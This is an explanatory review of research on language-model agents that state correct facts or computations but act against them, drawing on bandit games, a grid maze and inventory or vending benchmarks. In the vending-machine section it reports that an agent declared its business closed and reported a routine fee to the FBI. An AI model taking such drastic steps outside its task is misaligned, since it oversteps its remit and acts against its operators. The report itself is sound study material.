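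Changing the option labels from colours to numbers also had a large effect. With numbers, Gemma 2 27B tried almost 90% of the options in the ten-option game and 60% in the 20-option game. The payouts worked the same way, so a preference about reward shouldn't have changed. A likely explanation is that the numbers 0 to 9 are easier to work through systematically than a set of colours, because they have a familiar order.

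The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, had a cruder problem, which the team calls frequency bias. The team created histories with a few random button presses, then repeated the last press up to 100 times. The model usually chose the repeated button, and became more certain of it as the repetitions increased. It made this kind of choice 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model, whose choices were mostly greedy.

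The team counted a choice as greedy if the repeated button also had the best rewards. So whenever they recorded a "frequent" choice, another button in the history had given higher rewards. A preference for safe rewards can't explain these choices, because the better button was just as familiar. The small model seems to have copied the pattern in its prompt, much as the models in LMAct's Atari game repeated their last action.

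The evidence for the 27B model is less clear. It responded to rewards and mostly avoided the copying, as we would expect from a competent model that prefers familiar options. The effects of reasoning and number labels still suggest weak competence, but neither rules out some preference as well.

A cleaner test would make the untried button the safe choice. Suppose the prompt guarantees that green, which the model has never pressed, gives a reward of exactly 1 every time, while red has averaged 0.8 with large swings. A risk-averse model should switch to green immediately, while a model that repeats actions from its history should keep pressing red, even after writing that green has the higher reward.

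### Training, bonuses and trying everything first

If the problem is weak competence, practice should help. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement fine-tuning to train the 2B and 9B models on bandit problems drawn from a pool of 512, then tested them on new ones. The reward was the payout from each button press, with a penalty for any answer that contained no valid button.

The 2B model's regret fell, and the share of the ten buttons that it tried rose by 12 percentage points after a dip early in training. Its frequency bias also weakened. When the history contained no more than ten repetitions, the share of "frequent" choices fell from 70% to 35%, though it remained high after many repetitions. The results for the 9B model are mixed. The main text reports lower regret after training, but an appendix discusses a comparison in which the untrained 9B model did better. Schmied and colleagues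 suggest that the trained model may have done worse because it explored more and a 50-step game was too short for it to benefit.

They conclude that fine-tuning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap only in the 27B model, because the smaller ones struggled to compute UCB scores and put them in the required format. The fine-tuning results are for the 2B and 9B models, which played better and explored more afterward. This doesn't establish that they acted on a larger share of their correct computations.

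Doubling the limit on rationales during training from 256 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) also helped, bringing the 2B model up to the level of the fine-tuned 9B model. In LMAct's tic-tac-toe, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, training raised the 2B model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. The score reached only 0.45 when the prompt didn't list the legal moves, so some of the model's earlier trouble came from a lack of information about which moves it could make.

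Another version of the training added a bonus of 1 whenever the model tried a button for the first time in a game. The share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%, and regret fell further. The model could have become better at judging when exploration is worthwhile, but it could equally have acquired a new goal of trying new buttons. The buttons' true averages lay between 0 and 1, so in training the bonus alone was worth more than an average press of even the best button.

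Results from reward training can't easily separate the two readings, because such training can change what a model aims at as well as what it can do. The "try-all" experiment avoids this problem because it requires no training. The harness started the game with one press of every button, then let the model choose. Performance improved greatly at every model size, and in the April 2025 version Schmied and colleagues add that Gemma 2 27B performed almost as well as UCB.

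So the model could use the payouts sensibly once it had seen them all, and its main problem can't be a general inability to turn numbers into choices. But try-all also removes the only situation in which a greedy choice can differ from an optimal one. The experiment therefore links the failure to untried buttons, but it doesn't show whether the model couldn't get itself to explore or could but preferred not to, because either kind of model would do well under try-all.

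### Are transformers bad at running algorithms?

Van Duijn and colleagues offer a more general explanation of the gap. A language model can write a correct algorithm but make mistakes carrying it out because it loses track of values that change between steps, such as which pieces are on the board in a game where they appear and disappear between moves. They find this unsurprising because transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, were designed to process language through a kind of associative memory, not to follow a program line by line. They compare it with long division, which people can explain correctly and still get wrong.

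Part of the argument is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) puts the limit at roughly one step of computation per layer, so an algorithm that needs many repeated steps won't fit into a single pass. It cites work in which transformers trained to search networks of connected points learned a shortcut with a fixed number of steps, which stopped working on larger problems.

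The limit is much less severe when the model can write down intermediate results, since it makes a new pass for every token and can read what it has already written. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes how to build a transformer that uses this to simulate a simple general-purpose computer. At each step, the transformer writes out the memory cells that have changed, and later it looks up the latest value of whichever cell it needs. This proves that such a transformer can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one or that a model will record intermediate results carefully without being trained to.

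In any case, the explanation fits Gemma's bandit games badly. The hard part of UCB is the arithmetic, and the model usually identified the right button despite its arithmetic errors. It went wrong at the easy part, choosing the button with the largest score. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend passing the algorithm to an external program, which is sensible for long calculations. But here the program would return a list with infinity beside the untried buttons. The model had already written that list, so the program would solve the problem only if it also pressed the button.

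Experiments also show that training can teach a model this behaviour. Schmied and colleagues recorded 32,000 games played by UCB and trained models to imitate them. The models reached about the same regret as UCB, including a version that learned only the button presses and wrote no calculations. *When Greedy Wins* likewise reports performance comparable to UCB after training by imitation or reward. The transformer architecture evidently doesn't prevent a model from playing short bandit games well.

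A repeat of the test on smaller models fits the algorithm explanation better. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. To test whether this narrowed the knowing-doing gap, they gave the model a UCB task with three arms, again over 64 games of 50 steps. They compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they had started from.

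| Model | Best arm identified correctly | Acted on, when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.7% of steps | 41.6% |
| PaperGuide-7B | 16.5% of steps | 50.3% |

The improvement from 41.6% to 50.3% is encouraging, since the training was about papers, not slot machines. But it applies to only a small part of the games. The main problem for both models was computing the right answer, and at more than 80% of steps they computed a wrong one or gave none that counted. Naming one of three arms at random would be right about a third of the time, so many of these failures were probably incomplete or wrongly formatted answers.

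Chance also affects the second column, because a model that ignored its computation and picked an arm at random would match the correct answer about 33% of the time. Compared with that baseline, Qwen's 41.6% shows only a weak connection between computation and choice, and PaperGuide's 50.3% shows a somewhat stronger one. The two percentages also come from different steps, because the models were correct at different times, and PaperGuide's steps may have been easier.

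### Newer models

Most recent bandit experiments measure exploration without first having the model compute the right answer, so they can show whether greediness persists but can't by themselves show a knowing-doing gap.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between two planets, X and Y, to look for gold. The models could answer only with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, the models almost always started with X and then tended to stay with one planet for the whole game. At the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of the rounds in which they found nothing. Staying didn't reduce the gold they could expect to find, because the planets were equally good, but they couldn't have known that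 without trying both.

When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time, the models at that setting chose it in at least 95% of rounds. However, the better planet was always X, which they tended to choose first anyway, so the result is weak evidence that they would have found a better option elsewhere.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) shows the danger of settling early more clearly. In its experiment, an agent had 50 rounds to delegate tasks to one of two other agents. Over 30 repetitions, UCB usually found the better agent and still tried the other occasionally. The language models settled on one agent within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, and it was often the worse one.

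A model can settle on an option because of its name rather than its reward. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the options names that pointed either towards the best one or away from it. In a clothing scenario with three options and misleading names, OLMo-3.1-32B tried an average of 1.0 options over the first nine turns, meaning it stuck with its first choice. Its regret was 1.00 on the paper's normalised scale, compared with 0.00 when the names were helpful. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all three options and had a regret of 0.22 with misleading names. With five options it no longer tried everything, and in the plain bandit version it tried fewer than three on average. An agent that sticks to a promising name without trying the alternatives has no evidence of how its reward compares with theirs, so it isn't securing a safe reward.

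The closest thing to a knowing-doing test on frontier models is *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose batches of experiments from large sets of options, such as protein variants or reaction conditions. After each batch, the models received the measured results and chose again. This resembles a bandit with a huge number of arms, except that similar arms tend to have similar payouts, so a good player can learn about options it hasn't tried.

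The models wrote about exploration in 92% of their rationales, but they kept choosing candidates close to those already in the prompt and avoided the ones about which a statistical model was most uncertain. Akke and colleagues had another language model rate how strongly each rationale expressed an intention to explore. The ratings did not correlate with how rare or novel the chosen candidates were, and correlated only weakly with how much unexplored space the candidates covered.

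Akke and colleagues found that the models did choose the candidates their reasoning favoured, and concluded that the models meant to explore but were bad at it. On this account, a model treats a minor variation on an earlier experiment as exploration because it fails to recognise what would count as exploring. That isn't strictly a case of acting against a fact the model has stated correctly, although it resembles Gemma's "We'll explore these later" in a more capable model.

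Two further results support their view. When the models were given a tool that estimated each candidate's value and uncertainty, the link between intention and action became positive, though the models still explored less than the statistical methods behind the tool. When the researchers removed the history of earlier experiments from the prompt, the models started exploring again. Akke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were fixated on what was in the prompt and did not really prefer exploitation.

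A preference for safe bets might also explain the history result. Removing the history removes the list of experiments that have already worked, so a model with that preference would find safe bets harder to identify and might spread its choices more widely. The tool result is harder to explain this way. The estimates gave such a model an even better guide to the safest candidates, yet the models that said they would explore became more likely to do so.

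## A grid world: reporting a wall and walking into it

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a maze to separate what a model believes about its surroundings, what it prefers and what it does. The prompt showed the whole maze, so missing information can't explain a bad move. In a bandit task it could, because the player has to discover which button is best. In the maze experiment, a model correctly reported a wall and then walked into it.

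### A key, a door and three collisions

The model was gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. It had to steer a figure through a 9×9 grid, pick up a key, get through a locked door and reach a goal. The figure can stand on 39 of the cells. Its position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open together give 142 possible states. The grid world comes from an earlier study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026).

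At each step, the model received the whole grid as text and was told whether it held the key. It wrote out its reasoning and chose LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. It couldn't see its earlier moves, so after walking into a wall it received exactly the same prompt again. Only the randomness in how it generates text could then lead it to a different move. The experiment had 200 runs, with 3,194 decisions in total.

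The researchers tested what the model knew by asking it separate questions about the same grids, such as whether the cell immediately to the left was a wall. On 33 states chosen to study failures, it answered 93.9% of the wall questions correctly, or 97.0% when they took the most common of ten answers. They then examined 13 decisions, nine of which were mistakes. Three were moves into a wall, and in all three the model correctly reported that the way was blocked.

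Okcu and colleagues call these cases illustrative, and three collisions are too few to show much more than that. They don't report how many of the 3,194 moves hit a wall, or how often the model recognised a wall and avoided it.

The questions were also easier than the decision, as in the card-sorting task, because they pointed the model to the cell that mattered and explained what the four directions meant on the grid. The test was fairer than BALROG's in one respect, because the model faced some of the same distractions when it answered. The team had shown it parts of its original reasoning along with the question.

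A hidden goal probably doesn't explain the collisions, because this maze has no monsters to wait out and standing still brings the figure no closer to anything. It's harder to tell whether the model failed to use the information about the wall when choosing a direction, or used it and still chose the wrong one.

The collisions may also be weak evidence about newer models. When Arghal and colleagues tested models on mazes with hidden cells, gpt-oss-20b ran into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking didn't, though it headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.5 solves 96% of the mazes in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), where it has to read each maze from a picture.

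### Reading a belief from the activations

For the main analysis, Okcu and colleagues used probes instead of questions. They trained one probe to read the figure's position from the model's activations, another for whether the figure held the key and a third for whether the door was open. They did this both at the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and at the last three tokens of the reasoning. To get an action to compare with the belief at the earlier point, they also made the model choose a move straight from the prompt.

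Each probe gives probabilities, and multiplying them gives a belief about the whole state. If the probes put 0.6 on a certain cell, 0.9 on holding the key and 0.8 on the door being closed, that combination gets 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43. The team then rescaled the results so that the probabilities of the 142 possible states added up to 1.

On states they hadn't been trained on, the probes read the key and the door perfectly before reasoning and about 89% of the time after it. The key is easy to read because the prompt includes whether the model has it. Position was much harder. The probe found the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for guessing. It landed within one step of the right cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after.

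Being off by one cell matters a lot in a maze because the next cell can have completely different walls. In a comparison on 15 states, the model answered every question about neighbouring walls correctly, while the probes were 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the direction and on whether they used activations from before or after reasoning.

The model may still be able to use the figure's position despite the decline after reasoning. The grid remains in the prompt, where a transformer can attend to it, so the last few tokens of reasoning don't need to contain a copy of the position. The probes measure what is readable at one place in the network, which may be less than the model can use.

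### Inferring preferences from moves

To say that a move was wrong by the model's own standards, the team also needed to know what the model preferred. They estimated this with inverse reinforcement learning. Where ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns given rewards, this method looks for the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used more than 100,000 miles of taxi journeys around Pittsburgh to estimate how strongly drivers preferred or avoided different kinds of roads and turns.

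Real drivers don't always take the best route, so Ziebart and colleagues assumed that better routes are more likely, with the probability rising exponentially with the reward. Okcu and colleagues applied a similar rule to single moves:

P(move) = exp(value of the state it leads to) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all four moves)

Suppose UP leads to a state worth 1 and the other three moves lead to states worth 0. The rule gives UP a probability of 47.5% and each of the others 17.5%. The fitting procedure works in reverse, searching for the state values that make the model's actual moves most probable. The team calculated each state's value as a weighted sum of the model's typical activations in that state, and fitted the weights separately for moves made before and after reasoning.

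These values are preferences only in a thin sense, because the procedure fits them to the same kind of behaviour they are later used to judge. If the model always walked into the wall in a certain corner, the procedure would tend to give a high value to staying in that corner, and the collision would look like a success. A move stands out as a mistake when it doesn't fit the pattern of the model's other moves. Many sets of values can also explain the same moves, which limits what this method can reveal about goals.

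### Splitting the regret

Given a belief and a set of values, we can ask how much of a bad choice comes from not knowing the location and how much comes from ignoring what is known.

Suppose the probes put the figure in cell A with probability 0.8 and in cell B with probability 0.2. Going UP is worth 1 from A and nothing from B, while going LEFT is worth nothing from A and 1 from B. (The other two moves are worth nothing from either.)

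| Move | Value from A (belief 0.8) | Value from B (belief 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| LEFT | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The model goes LEFT, for an expected reward of 0.2. Someone who knew the true cell would always choose the correct move and get 1, so the expected regret is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Given its belief about the cell, the best the model could do is go UP, for an expected reward of 0.8. So 0.6 of the regret comes from choosing LEFT instead of UP, and the remaining 0.2 comes from uncertainty about the cell.

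The general version works the same way. Write b(s) for the probability that the belief gives to state s, V(s, a) for the value of the state that move a leads to from s, and a* for the move the model made. The expected regret is

Δ = Σ b(s) × max V(s, a) − Σ b(s) × V(s, a*)

where the sums run over states and "max" picks the best move. Now subtract and add back the expected value of the best single move under the belief, which is max Σ b(s) × V(s, a). The regret splits into two parts, Δ = R + I:

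R = max Σ b(s) × V(s, a) − Σ b(s) × V(s, a*)

I = Σ b(s) × max V(s, a) − max Σ b(s) × V(s, a)

The two terms of I differ in the order of "max" and "Σ". In the first, the model learns the state before choosing, so it can pick a different move in each state, while in the second it has to pick one move for all of them. I is therefore the value of perfect information, or how much the model would gain by finding out exactly where it is. Okcu and colleagues call R the belief-action gap. Neither R nor I can be negative. In the example, R is 0.6 and I is 0.2. If the model had gone UP, R would have been 0 and I would still have been 0.2.

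This gives a clear measure of the difference between ignorance and the other two explanations. A large I points to missing knowledge, while a large R means the move was poor even given the model's knowledge. R doesn't distinguish a mistake in choosing the move from a goal that the fitted values leave out.

### Does reasoning close the gap?

| Average over decisions | All 3,194, before reasoning | All 3,194, after | 762 with unfamiliar states, before | 762 with unfamiliar states, after |
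|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Spread of the belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After the model reasons, the belief-action gap is much smaller, but the decoded belief is more spread out and the value of perfect information is higher. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs but does not make its beliefs about its location more precise.

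A worse probe could also produce this pattern. In the two-cell example, if the model stayed the same and still went LEFT, but the probe got worse at reading the position and gave each cell 0.5, UP and LEFT would have the same expected value, so R would drop from 0.6 to 0. I would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the total would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Hardly any move looks inconsistent with the belief when the probe can't distinguish between positions. The probes did get worse after reasoning, so this may explain some of the fall in R.

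The team repeated the analysis on the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning. R still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, but the problem remains because the belief spread out in these decisions too. After reasoning, the probes located only 13.1% of unfamiliar positions exactly, so nearly all of the 2,465 decisions must involve states that the probes had trained on.

The fitted preferences are a bigger weakness. On states not used in the fitting, they predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning and only 29.2% of those it made without reasoning. Picking one of the four moves at random would predict 25% correctly. Without reasoning, the model also chose some moves far more often than others, so always guessing the most common one might have done as well or better.

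If the fitted values favour UP and the model goes LEFT, R rises whether the model acted against its preferences or the fitted values were wrong. R was higher before reasoning, which is also when the fitted values predicted worst, so part of the later fall in R could reflect a better fit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a very mild mistake about how preferences lead to behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards.

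As a check, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of values to the moves of a planner that always takes a shortest path. In a separate four-room grid, accuracy was 45.4% when the values were fitted to the model's moves and 96.0% when they were fitted to the planner's. They take this to mean that the activations contain a cleaner ranking of the moves than the model's behaviour shows.

The check doesn't establish that I-type ignorance is a poor explanation for the mistakes. The main grid has only 142 states, and each comes with thousands of activation numbers. As long as the activations differ from one state to the next, a weighted sum can give almost every state whatever value fits the planner's moves, so the ranking could come from the planner. The check does show that the method can recover consistent preferences when they exist, which makes it more likely that gpt-oss-20b's moves were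 erratic or followed something other than a simple ranking of neighbouring states.

### Settling on a move halfway through

Comparing the start and end of the reasoning can't show where a decision goes wrong, so the team interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions. At each point they added text that forced an immediate answer and recorded the probability of each move. The *commitment point* is the earliest interruption after which the most probable move never changes.

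The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The favourite changed six times on average before that point. In 753 decisions, the team could identify the sentence where the model announced its choice. In all but one of these, the favourite had settled before the announcement, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

Other reasoning models also settle on an answer early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could often decode a model's final answer to easy factual questions almost from the start of its reasoning, while the answer to hard science questions emerged more gradually. The grid results fit this fairly well, since the model settled about a third of the way through its shortest reasoning and 60% of the way through its longest.

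Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested gpt-oss-20b itself on maths, logic and science problems. The model settled on an answer between 43% and 68% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the task, usually in one sharp step, whereas Okcu and colleagues describe a gradual process. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Scalena and colleagues kept only problems where reasoning made a large difference to the model's confidence, which favours big jumps. The smooth curves from the grid are also averages over many decisions, so they would look smooth even if each decision had a sudden jump at a different point.

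The model also started with a bias toward RIGHT. Before any reasoning, it already gave RIGHT a probability of 0.66 when it eventually chose that move, compared with 0.14 for UP or DOWN when it eventually chose those. Decisions that ended in RIGHT also settled earliest. RIGHT looks more like a default that the reasoning sometimes has to overcome than a considered preference, although in a fixed maze it may have been the obvious move in some places.

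### When a good choice turns bad

If the model chose badly because it lacked knowledge, its answers about the grid should get worse when its preferred move gets worse. To test this, the team examined 46 of the model's decisions and asked it six questions at each point in the reasoning: whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open.

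The answers barely changed, with accuracy at 82.8% before commitment and 83.0% after it. The favourite move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The favourite went from an optimal move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of these.

Those 66 cases are weaker evidence of a knowing-doing gap than the wall collisions. The six questions cover the key, the door and the cells next to the figure, but choosing the shortest route also depends on what lies further away. A driver at a junction can know exactly which streets are open and still not know which one leads to the station. The model may likewise have known about every wall beside it and been mistaken about the way to the key. (The changes are also in what the model would have chosen if interrupted, and it could still recover before making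 its move.)

In the other 95 cases, at least one answer was wrong, so ignorance may have contributed. The answers also helped predict when the language model's favourite move was about to change from optimal to bad. A statistical model that used only the reasoning's progress and the current move probabilities scored 0.273 at this prediction, compared with 0.066 for random guessing. Adding the answers and the language model's uncertainty about them raised the score to 0.334. The language model's knowledge of its surroundings therefore had some connection to its choices, even though its answers rarely changed at the same moment as its favourite move.

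### Changing the words and changing the activations

To test what drives the model's choices, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model mostly followed the transplanted reasoning, even though the correct grid was still in the prompt. On average, it gave the move from that reasoning a probability of 60–67%, compared with 13–17% for the move it had originally chosen for the prompt. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice only 5.8% of the time.

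This suggests how a model could report a wall correctly and still walk into it. The model looks back at the grid to answer a direct question, but it bases its move on the reasoning it has already written, even where that reasoning doesn't match the grid.

A single added sentence often changed the model's choice. The team interrupted the reasoning and inserted a remark that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's current second choice. The model switched every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. So a model that has "committed" to a move can still switch, and the commitment point shows only that it didn't switch when its reasoning wasn't interrupted.

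Editing the activations had much less effect. The team edited them at the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced answer, where a probe could read how settled the model's decision was. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random direction. Swapping in a small part of the activations from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the activations for all 12 tokens at the most effective single layer produced it 20.8% of the time.

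Inserting a sentence and editing activations had strikingly different effects, but the comparison is uneven. The inserted sentence names the new move just before the model has to answer. The activation edits leave the model able to read all its earlier reasoning, including any arguments for the old move. The probe also measured how strongly the model favoured some move, not which move it favoured, so there was no particular reason to expect an edit at that spot to control the direction of the move.

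In their own grid, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a version where the figure or the goal had moved. Doing this at one layer changed none of 456 moves, but doing it at every layer at once did change the model's move. The information was apparently spread across the network, so after an edit to one layer, the other layers still held enough of it to produce the original move.

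Other experiments also find that the information a probe can read from a model often differs from what drives the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour, while removing features that the probe and the model shared changed the output much more often. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the opposite case, where editing a model's activations could steer it on a task even though none of the decoders tested could read the task from those activations.

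The text experiments count against Broersen's claim that what a chatbot says is never the basis for what it does, at least for words already written in the reasoning. But the inserted sentence, "the correct move is LEFT", stated a conclusion, and the knowing-doing gap concerns facts. In the bandit game, Gemma's printed response stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them. To see whether gpt-oss-20b fails in the same way, researchers could insert "the cell to the left is a wall" just before it moves left. If it still moves left, it has failed to draw the conclusion from a fact it has just read. If it moves in another direction, the wall was probably missing from its reasoning, even though it could have reported the wall when asked.

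## Managing a supply chain: naming the problem and ordering wrongly

A bad move in the maze wastes a step or two, whereas a bad order in a business can cost money for weeks. The manager also has to guess the cause of the trouble from late ships and odd sales figures. A language model that loses money in this job may have guessed the cause wrong, or guessed it right and still ordered badly.

### Vending machines and supermarkets

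In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run, with a daily fee of $2. Every model had runs that collapsed, usually in the same way. The agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email, assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, and failed to restock because they came later in the day. Instead of waiting, it got sidetracked. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed and then reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. These failures started with a false belief about the delivery, so they look more like ignorance than a knowing-doing gap.

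Newer models run the machine much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the test, GPT-6 Astra finishes a simulated year with $15,515 on average, about twice as much as GPT-5.5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's summary of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*. But a bank balance, like a game score, doesn't show why an agent did badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, makes the same point about final outcomes in general.

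Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetailBench*, looked more closely at the decisions. Their agents ran a supermarket for up to 180 days, and the team compared them with an "oracle", a fixed set of rules that had access to facts hidden from the agents. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, finished with a net worth of 24,351, compared with the oracle's 131,510.

One hidden fact was each supplier's quality, which the oracle read directly and the agents had to infer from return rates and customer reviews. Across all the models, the agents chose the cheapest of five suppliers 55.6% of the time and the best one 21.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure to turn evidence into action, but they didn't grade what the agents believed, so an agent that bought from a bad supplier may not have realized it was bad. The oracle also managed 38 products a day and the agents managed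 eight at most, so part of the difference comes from work the agents left undone.

### What hidden facts are worth

Suppose an agent spends $9,000 running a warehouse. A perfect reasoner with the same weekly reports would spend $7,000, and one who could also see every hidden fact would spend $5,000. Compared with the second reasoner, the agent wasted $4,000:

9000 − 5000 = (9000 − 7000) + (7000 − 5000)

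The last $2,000 is the value of perfect information, as in the maze, and no agent could have saved it. Comparing the agent with a policy that sees the hidden facts gives only the $4,000 total, which combines the loss from what the agent couldn't have known with the loss from its mistakes. *AIM-Bench* (2025), an earlier test of models as inventory managers, has this problem more severely because it compares models with the best set of orders in hindsight.

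Researchers need the $7,000 figure to remove the unavoidable part. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) designed an inventory task in which they could estimate that figure.

### Twenty-six weeks of orders

The agent runs the import desk of an electronics company for 26 weeks and has to keep the total cost as low as possible. It starts with 80 units and normally sells about 20 a week. Every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and every unit of demand it can't meet costs $20. Shipping by sea through the Suez Canal has a base price of $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, arrives the next week and is limited to 20 units a week. The agent can also lock in the current freight rate for several weeks, pay $40 to inspect a delivery, or buy a report on the true state of the canal or its main supplier.

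Six hidden factors cause the trouble: demand, the supplier, freight rates, the port, product quality and the canal. Each switches at random between normal and bad conditions, and the agent sees only symptoms, some misleading. The supplier's scorecard looks one grade better than it should, and canal traffic collapses the same way in a false alarm and in the first week of a real closure.

The agent must write a rationale for each order before the simulation advances, so each run produces 26 statements of what the agent thought was happening. A small language model listed the factors that the agent described as current problems in each rationale.

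The agent's orders never affect the six factors. A random seed fixes the sequence of congestion, surges and closures in advance, so every policy run on the same seed faces the same events. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds, leaving out those with too little disruption to separate good decisions from bad ones.

### A reference that sees only the reports

The fair reference receives the same weekly reports as the agent. From these it maintains a belief about the hidden state, of the same kind as the one in the maze. As *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains, an optimal policy needs nothing from the history except this belief. Bayes' rule updates it every week:

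new probability of a state ∝ P(this week's symptoms | state) × P(state, given last week's belief)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the policy rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, a clear port has a 6% chance of starting to back up each week. Suppose ships now wait several days for a berth, and a wait that long is three times as likely at a port that is backing up as at a clear one. Ignoring other causes, the probability that the port is backing up rises to

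(0.06 × 3) ÷ (0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × 1) ≈ 16%

One slow week therefore isn't strong evidence of trouble. To choose an action, the policy draws about 200 possible futures from its belief, tests a short list of orders and protective measures against each future, and picks the cheapest option. Deb and Krishnan call this policy an oracle too, although it never sees the hidden state.

At the other end of the scale is a textbook rule that ignores every symptom. Each week it orders enough to bring the stock on hand and in transit up to a fixed target, which works out at about 93 units. An agent's *skill* is its position between the two:

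skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of oracle)

On seed 1 the simple rule cost $9,101, the oracle averaged $6,932 over 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539:

(9101 − 8539) ÷ (9101 − 6932) = 562 ÷ 2169 ≈ 0.26

The model captured about a quarter of the oracle's savings. A skill of 0 means it did no better than the simple rule, and a negative skill means it did worse.

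Deb and Krishnan go too far when they attribute any shortfall on this scale entirely to how an agent acts on its beliefs, and not to how it forms them. The fair reference excludes the value of information that nobody had, but an agent can still misread the reports it received. Only the agent's rationales can show whether it read them correctly.

The comparison also somewhat favors the oracle, which uses the simulation's true probabilities, such as how often a port backs up and how long it stays that way, while the prompt only describes the factors in words.

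### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

| Model | Problems named | Average delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds cheaper than simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

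All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week each one began, but the models' costs were very different. Grok and DeepSeek named problems slightly faster than the other two, but their average skill was negative.

DeepSeek usually did better than its average suggests. It beat the simple rule on more than half the seeds, and its median skill was positive, so some very expensive runs pulled the average down. Skill also exaggerates losses on seeds where the oracle saves little. Spending $1,200 more than the simple rule gives a skill of −0.55 on seed 1, but −2 on a seed where the oracle saves only $600. Each model played each seed only once, so we don't know how much its cost would vary between runs of the same seed.

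A bigger problem is that the detection rate ignores false alarms. An agent that named all six factors every week would detect every problem immediately. Deb and Krishnan don't report how often the models named a factor that was fine, and their labels may not be reliable enough to measure this. When a second language model graded 100 of the rationales, its labels matched the first model's on the real problems in 89% of them, but the two models' full lists were identical in only 43%.

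This matters most for Grok and DeepSeek, because false alarms can lead to unnecessary spending. Their quick diagnoses might come partly from a tendency to report problems too readily. If so, some of their losses come from wrong beliefs, and the claim that all four models identified the hidden conditions about equally well overstates Grok's and DeepSeek's accuracy.

### Empty shelves in the weeks that matter most

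Deb and Krishnan also measured a "knowing-doing rate":

P(stockout this week | the agent names a real problem this week)

A stockout is a week in which the agent can't meet all the demand. On the seeds with long port congestion and rising demand, the stockout rate was between 34% and 43%. This rate is a poor measure of how well models act on what they know, because a model can avoid stockouts by overpaying for protection. Ranking the models by it would put Claude Sonnet 5 last and Grok first, although Sonnet's costs were much lower.

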